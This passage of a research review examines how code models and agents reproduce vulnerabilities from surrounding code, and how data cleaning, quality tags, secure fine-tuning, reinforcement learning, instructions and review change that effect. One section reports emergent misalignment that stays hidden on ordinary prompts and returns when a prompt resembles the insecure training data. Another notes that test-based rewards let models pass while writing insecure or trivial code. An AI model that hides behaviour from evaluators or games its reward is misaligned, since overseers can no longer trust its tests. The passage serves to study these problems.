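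In OpenEMR, a medical records system, a page for amending patient records let any logged-in user make changes. The correct permission appeared in a different file, while similar pages had no check. Models given only the file to be completed wrote no secure versions in 18 attempts, and they wrote at most three with any ordinary method of retrieving related code. When the researchers supplied the relevant safeguards, the models wrote 12 secure versions, and in four other attempts they checked the permission only after processing the request.

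Retrieving more code does not solve the problem. When one retrieval method could return 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the share of contexts with an insecure example rose from 41% to 90%, and the share of secure programs fell from 16.6% to 14.6%. The extra insecure examples may have caused this fall, but longer contexts also make safeguards harder to use. Moving the safeguard to the middle of the context reduced the share of secure programs by 5.9 points in 64,000-token contexts, compared with 0.6 points in 4,000-token contexts.

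Agents that read an insecure example wrote working but exploitable code in 61.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% when they had not read one. This difference is weaker evidence than the controlled edits, because the agents chose what to read and may have read different code on harder tasks. Agents that read a safeguard did not use it in 41% of runs. Only 15.8% of these runs ended in secure code, compared with 34.5% of the runs in which agents read a safeguard and used it.

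### A study that found almost no effect

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reached the opposite conclusion. For each of 200 C and C++ functions from real projects, they gave six models either the vulnerable or the patched version and asked for a new function in the same programming style. A language model then judged whether the new function contained the same class of vulnerability as the original.

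| Model | Vulnerable after patched code | Vulnerable after vulnerable code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 46.5% | 1.0 |
| o3 | 40.5% | 45.0% | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 53.0% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5% | 49.0% | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.5% | 48.0% | 2.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.5% | 50.5% | 3.0 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Wu and colleagues conclude that modern models resist reproducing vulnerabilities from a single example. But the study was too small to support a conclusion that strong. With 200 functions per group and rates near 50%, a difference has to reach about ten points to be significant, so the study would usually have missed effects as small as the 3.4 points in the backend experiment or the 6.3 points in CASE-Bench.

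All six differences are also positive. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. The models all saw the same functions, so their results are not fully independent, but the pattern looks more like a small effect than no effect.

The paper's counts suggest a larger effect than its table. For the average model, 47.8 of the 200 new functions were vulnerable only after vulnerable code, and 31.2 only after patched code. The net increase is 16.6 functions, or 8.3 percentage points, but the table gives an average of 3.3. Wu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They also used a test that treats the two groups as unrelated, although every function appears in both. A test on the matched pairs could have been more sensitive.

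The judging was a further weakness. In another experiment in the same paper, the six models scored only 0.61–0.66 at detecting vulnerabilities, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Errors like these make real differences look smaller. Suppose a judge flags 65% of vulnerable functions and 35% of safe ones. If flawed context makes ten more functions in every hundred vulnerable, the judge flags only three more, because 10 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 3.

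The most important design difference is probably the task. The main prompt told the model to solve a different problem in a different domain, so the flaw in the example often had no obvious place in the new function. Sun and colleagues also found little effect when the existing vulnerabilities did not apply to the task. The table orders the experiments by how closely the new code matched the existing code.

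| Experiment | Relation of the existing code to the task | How researchers judged security | Effect of insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, C and C++ | Similar operation in the same project | Exploit | 35.4-point gap |
| Yu and colleagues, one added example | Same untrusted input, no check | Exploit and functional tests | 6.3 points more exploitable code |
| Sun and colleagues, web backends | Separate application, shared vulnerability classes | Exploits and functional tests | 7.8-point gap |
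| Wu and colleagues | Different problem in a different domain | Language model | 3.3-point gap, not significant |

The effect sizes are not strictly comparable, because Yu and colleagues measured the effect of adding one example beside a safeguard, while the other three figures come from comparing secure context with insecure context.

The unrelated task may not fully explain the small effect. Wu and colleagues also tried three other prompts, including one that told the model to mirror the example's input validation and its error handling "or lack thereof". If the unrelated task were the only reason, that prompt should have produced a larger effect. The paper reports consistent results across all the prompts, but it gives no figures for the other three, and the same unreliable method of judging could have hidden a difference.

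Temperature may also have contributed, since a low setting can hide a real effect. Wu and colleagues set it to 0 for every model except o3, which does not allow that setting. A repeat of the experiment would show which of these differences matters most if it used the same pairs of functions, a task that calls for the same kind of check, several samples at temperature 1, and an exploit for each task.

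## Training and instructions that change the effect

A remedy can improve a model's code in every context, or it can narrow the gap in quality between clean and flawed contexts. Suppose a model writes secure code in 80% of attempts beside secure code and in 40% beside insecure code. A change that raises these figures to 90% and 50% is useful but leaves the gap at 40 points. A change that raises only the second figure, to 70%, cuts the gap to 10 points. Most of the training studies described below measured general quality rather than the gap, so applying their results to flawed contexts takes some extra reasoning.

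### Cleaner training data

If models learn flaws from existing code, removing those flaws before training could help. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) reviews several studies of code smells, which are signs of poor design or style rather than bugs. In one study, Siddiq and colleagues trained ten small models on three datasets. The most common smells in the training code were also the most common in the models' output, although the researchers did not test whether one caused the other.

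Xue and colleagues built SmellCC, a tool that rewrites programs to remove code smells. It removed 91.6% of the smells from a Python dataset and kept 91.3% of the code correct, so it may have introduced some bugs. After fine-tuning on the cleaned data, DeepSeek-V2 produced 79.6% fewer smells and Qwen-Coder 83.1% fewer.

Whether cleaning also narrows the context gap depends on the method. In the earlier invented example, careful authors put a flaw in 5% of their functions and careless authors in 30%. Developers could drop three-quarters of the careless authors' files, or keep every file and repair nine-tenths of the flaws.

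| Training data | Flaw rate with no context | After three clean functions | After three flawed functions | Context gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10% | 7.3% | 29.5% | 22.3 |
| Most careless files dropped | 6.5% | 5.6% | 28.3% | 22.7 |
| Most flaws repaired | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 |

Dropping flawed files from the training data makes careless authors rarer in it, so the model writes fewer flaws when it has no context. But three flawed functions in a row are still strong evidence of a careless author, and after them the model predicts flaws almost as often as it would if the files had not been dropped. Repairing the flaws lowers the flaw rate for both careless and careful authors, which also narrows the gap between them.

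Repairing flawed training code should do less to prevent pattern copying. Correct code is full of repetition, so a model trained only on correct code would still learn to repeat patterns in a file, including flaws. Developers can also repair only the flaws they find, so many long-lived bugs and missing security checks would remain in the training data.

Cleaning reduces flaws that come from training more than flaws that come from the context. Paul and colleagues describe a study in which Feischl and Kern had models translate programs from one language to another. The translations seemed to have the code smells that the models had learned for the target language, and smells in the original program did not carry over.

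Automatic checkers can make this kind of training look better than it is. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and re-tested ten techniques on four models. The baseline was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several programs and a ranking tool picks one. Techniques that involved further training clearly beat this baseline only on issue counts from their own analyzers. Only 70 of the 628 studies had measured any quality besides the one they were trying to improve.

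### Quality tags

Codex's developers suggested another approach, which is to keep the poor code in the training data but label each piece of code as high or low quality. Users would then ask for the high-quality kind.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this with Python style. They used a checker to find violations of PEP8, Python's style guide, in 1.5 million Python files, and put a "good" or "bad" tag before each line according to its score. They then trained a 124-million-parameter model on 3.32 billion tokens with the ordinary next-token loss. To get well-styled code, they started the output with a "good" tag. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later account of the experiment, adds that they blocked the "bad" tag during generation but let the model write a new "good" tag before each line.

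In principle, a tag that gives the quality of the next piece of code leaves the model less reason to infer it from the surrounding code. In the example of the invented authors, suppose developers tag each function using a checker that catches 80% of flaws and raises no false alarms. If the next function is tagged "good", its chance of being flawed is 7.7% after three flawed functions and 1.5% after three clean ones, so the gap falls from 22 points to about 6. The gap stays at 22 points for a kind of flaw that the checker always misses, because the tag carries no information about it.

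Korbak and colleagues scored 4,096 unprompted samples from each model. Training with tags led to fewer style violations than ordinary training. Filtering, which dropped the files with the worst average scores, reduced violations further. For toxic language, one of the two other problems they studied, tags lowered the average score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

Both methods may have made the models less capable. On HumanEval, the models trained with tags or filtering did worse than the one with ordinary training, though the filtered model caught up when models had 100 attempts per problem. A second measure compared each model's predictions with those of a larger Codex model, and the filtered model's predictions differed most. That measure favors ordinary training, since Codex was trained that way.

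Tags also worked best when used from the start of training. Models that had ordinary training for the first 50% or 90% of the data, and feedback on quality only after that, never matched the model that had tags throughout. Tagging individual lines or sentences worked much better than tagging whole documents, possibly because a tag for a whole file cannot mark where good code follows bad code.

In the experiment's closest test of a context gap, another language model wrote prompts to provoke style violations and improved them over ten rounds. Tags and filtering limited violations most effectively, but violations kept increasing with no clear plateau. The experiment did not measure the gap itself, because it did not compare clean and flawed prompts for the same task.

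A comment in the prompt can sometimes work like a tag without any special training. *StarCoder* (2023) reports a test in which each HumanEval prompt began with a file name and a comment containing the phrase "the correct implementation". This prefix raised StarCoder's pass@1 from 33.6% to 40.8%, but it made almost no difference to StarCoderBase, a closely related model, and CodeGen-16B-Mono did worse with it. The researchers added the prefix to stop models from leaving functions empty, so StarCoder's gain may come mostly from fewer empty functions.

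### Fine-tuning on secure code

*Large Language Models for Code* (2023) found that the comment "The following code is secure" did not make CodeGen-2.7B's code more secure. The paper's more effective method, SVEN, trains two short series of vectors, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. The vectors affect the model much as earlier context would, and the model's weights stay unchanged.

The training data are 803 pairs of functions from before and after a security fix. In the code that a fix changed, training makes the secure version more likely with the secure label and less likely with the vulnerable label. In the rest of the code, it keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones so that the model can still write working programs.

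The secure label raised the share of CodeGen-2.7B's programs that passed a CodeQL security check from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the vulnerable label lowered it by 22.3 points, with the same model weights in both cases. The secure label also lowered pass@1 on HumanEval from 14.0% to 11.7%. Training on a collection 19 times larger gave worse results because it still included changes unrelated to security.

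Lowering the temperature made code generated with the secure label more secure but had little effect on the original model's code. This fits the theory that low temperature helps only when secure code is already the more likely output. For the original model, vulnerable code was probably more likely on some tasks and secure code on others, so the effects roughly canceled out.

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes SafeCoder, which adds examples of secure code to ordinary instruction tuning. Across six models and 60 scenarios, about 90% of the resulting code was secure, roughly 30 percentage points more than for either the base models or the same models after ordinary instruction tuning. Ordinary instruction tuning by itself therefore did little to improve security.

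These are large general improvements, but they could leave most of the context gap in place. GPT-5.6 Sol's odds of writing secure code were about 14 times lower in the insecure C/C++ repositories than in the secure ones. If insecure surroundings had the same effect on CodeGen-2.7B, its success rate would fall from 59.1% to 9.4% without SVEN and from 92.3% to 46.1% with it. SVEN would make secure code about five times as common in insecure surroundings, but it would narrow the gap only from 50 percentage points to 46.

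### Rewards for passing tests

Fine-tuning on examples still uses likelihood, with better code to imitate. Reinforcement learning from tests changes the goal. The two kinds of training try to maximize different quantities:

next-token training: log p(the programmer's code | context)

reinforcement learning: Σ p(program | context) × reward(program)

In the second formula, the sum runs over the programs that the model might write, and the reward might be 1 if a program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. A program that repeats a bug from the file and fails the tests gets a reward of 0, even if most programmers would have written the same thing.

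Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible result of training is:

p_new(program) ∝ p_old(program) × exp(reward/β)

In the earlier example of loops with the `<=` slip, the bug had a probability of 1/2 after flawed loops, the correct operator 1/4, and other failing options 1/4. If only the correct operator passes and β is 0.25, a pass multiplies a program's weight by about 55, which raises the correct operator to 95% and lowers the bug to 3.5%.

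Two programs that both pass the tests have the same reward, even if one has a flaw that the tests miss, so according to the formula, training leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. In the next example, again with invented numbers, the tests cannot distinguish secure programs from insecure ones.

| Context and training | Secure | Works but insecure | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure context, before | 45% | 15% | 40% |
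| Secure context, after | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Insecure context, before | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| Insecure context, after | 25% | 74% | 1% |

Training makes secure programs more common in both contexts because it removes almost all the broken ones. But it widens the gap from 30 points to 49, and nearly three-quarters of programs in the insecure context are insecure after training. Real training doesn't fully reach this ideal result and can also change behavior that the tests don't check, so the example shows only that a reward for passing tests doesn't directly encourage security.

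Current models often write working but insecure code. In a benchmark of web backends that Kadam cites, exploits succeeded against about half of the correct programs. In Kadam's own tests, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks from SusVibes, a repository benchmark. These figures do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but they fit what we would expect if developers mainly reward passing tests.

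Developers can add exploits or a code analyzer to the reward. However, an exploit tests only for the vulnerability it targets, and models can learn to satisfy an analyzer without writing better code. Kadam's review found cases where reinforcement learning on a single quality score led models to produce trivial programs.

Preference training has a similar limit, because it rewards only what reviewers notice. A reviewer comparing two versions of a function may choose the one that matches the project's style without noticing that it lacks a length check.

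The agents in the C/C++ experiment ran on models that had already gone through post-training, so current post-training does not remove the effect. Researchers could measure how much it helps by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same tasks in the same secure and insecure contexts. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun and colleagues recommend that developers include many tasks with vulnerable existing code in training. Training on these tasks with a reward that also checks for those vulnerabilities would target the context gap directly.

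### Bad behavior that returns in familiar contexts

Further training can also hide a bad behavior instead of removing it. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without warning the user can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three common remedies:

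- mix harmless conversations into the training data
- train on harmless conversations afterward
- change the training prompts so that the bad behavior seems acceptable

All three remedies greatly reduced harmful answers to ordinary test questions, often to almost none. The researchers then asked the model to write its answer inside a Python string, so that the test resembled the insecure training data.

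| Training of GPT-4o | Harmful answers, ordinary prompt | Harmful answers, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversations | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | about 0.04% | 0.41% |

Mixing in harmless conversations made the model look safe on ordinary prompts even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. Training on harmless conversations afterward worked much better but did not remove the behavior completely.

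Changing the training prompts had a similar weakness. After training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes, GPT-4.1 gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary prompts, but 7.1% of its answers were harmful when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can learn to confine a behavior to contexts like the ones where it learned it. They counted harmful answers to general questions rather than flaws in code, and their fine-tuning data contained far more insecure code than a normal training set would, so their results do not show that data cleaning or secure-code tuning fails. However, a developer who tests a remedy only on clean prompts could get excellent results from a model that still writes flawed code when the code around it is flawed. Models trained with quality tags also need testing on prompts that contain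 flawed code, because this training deliberately teaches them to write poor code after a "bad" tag.

### Instructions

Users who cannot retrain a model can still give it instructions. The experiments on buggy examples, commented-out code and C/C++ repositories each included at least one instruction.

| Instruction | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write correct code even if earlier code has bugs | Codex | Small improvement; most of the gap remained |
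| Do not refer to the commented-out code | Copilot and Cursor | 5–22% fewer defects |
| Follow the repository's structure and style | Five coding agents | Gap of 39–55 points, compared with 25–49 without an instruction |
| Avoid bringing in bugs from existing code, or follow security best practices | Five coding agents | Gap of 11–32 points |

The percentages for commented-out code understate how much the instruction reduced the comments' effect, because Huang and colleagues calculated them from all defects, including those the assistants would have produced without any comment. The next table compares the reduction with the increase the comment had caused, in defects per 1,000 outputs. It uses the prompts from the instruction test, in which the defective comment was one line below the gap.

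| Assistant and model | No comment | Defective comment | Comment and instruction | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 567 | 471 | 55% |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 630 | 567 | 29% |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 499 | 390 | all of it |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 751 | 714 | 23% |

The instruction removed the whole increase in one case and between about a quarter and a half of it in the others. It was easy to follow because it named the exact code to ignore, but in a repository, a user usually does not know which code is flawed.

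Sun and colleagues found that asking agents to follow the house style widened the context gap for all five models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 55 points. The effect was similar for web backends, where the style instruction doubled the drop that insecure neighboring applications caused in GLM 5.3's success rate, to 9 points. Secure neighbors also helped more with the instruction. Many teams have good reasons to ask for a consistent style, but doing so also makes agents more likely to copy vulnerabilities.

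The security reminder told agents to follow best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure results from 42% to 68% in the insecure C/C++ repositories and from 91% to 100% in the secure ones. The gap between the two narrowed from 49 points to 32, partly because the share in the secure repositories could rise by only nine points.

In the backend experiment, the reminder greatly improved the agents' work even without neighboring applications. Insecure neighbors still did some harm, while secure ones added little or no benefit, perhaps because the reminder had already prompted the agents to add the same protections.

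The third instruction was "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." In the C/C++ repositories, it narrowed the gap for every agent. It worked better than the security reminder for the two OpenAI models and worse for the other three. In web backends, it canceled the harm from insecure neighboring code for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

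The same warning also made secure neighboring code less helpful than it had been with the style instruction. Sun and colleagues conclude that caution makes agents rely less on existing code, whether or not it is secure. This makes sense, because the warning does not identify the bugs. An agent that overlooks a missing check cannot tell that code from secure code, so it can only rely less on both.

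In the cache model, this kind of caution corresponds to a larger γ, which gives nearby code less weight. In the earlier example with three occurrences of a flawed token, raising γ from 1 to 5 lowers that token's probability from 0.76 to 0.41. If the nearby code had instead used a correct token with a global probability of 0.5, the same change would lower its probability from 0.88 to 0.69.

However, the style instruction also told agents to explore the neighboring applications and follow them, so some of the lost benefit may come from leaving out that request rather than from the warning.

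General requests for good code are less reliable than these results might suggest. Kadam found that when models had a single attempt, asking for quality increased the number of maintainability problems in every model's code. Kadam also describes SlopCodeBench, a test in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became more verbose and its structure got worse. Instructions about quality improved the initial code but did not slow its decline as the agents built on their own earlier flaws.

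### Review after writing

Sun and colleagues suggest that coding tools add a review step after the model finishes the code, because agents could usually identify the vulnerabilities in code they had just written.

Suppose that 50% of an agent's programs are vulnerable in insecure repositories and 10% in secure ones. If the agent then reviewed its code and fixed 70% of the vulnerabilities in both cases, roughly the share that those agents identified, the rates would fall to 15% and 3%, and the gap would shrink from 40 points to 12. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the agent fixes every vulnerability it finds and does not break correct code during review.

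Having models revise their programs in response to an analyzer's warnings can make the programs less correct. When Kadam tested such a loop on HumanEval+, pass@1 fell by up to 9.94 points, even though the models also had tests to check their revisions. The loss did not appear on problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, so it may partly reflect how familiar the models were with HumanEval+.

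Kadam also found that best-of-n sampling matched or beat a separate reviewing agent in most comparisons with the same number of model calls. That result may not hold for copied flaws. In *Coding in a Bubble*, models assigned such high probability to the bugs they reproduced that, for a flaw that depends on one token, eight independent samples at temperature 1 would have only about a 13% chance of including an alternative. The ranking tool would also have to rank that alternative higher, but ordinary tests often miss vulnerabilities.

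Even a successful review of the new code leaves the original flaw in the repository, where an agent may copy it again. Sun and colleagues therefore also advise developers to fix existing vulnerabilities before giving agents new work.
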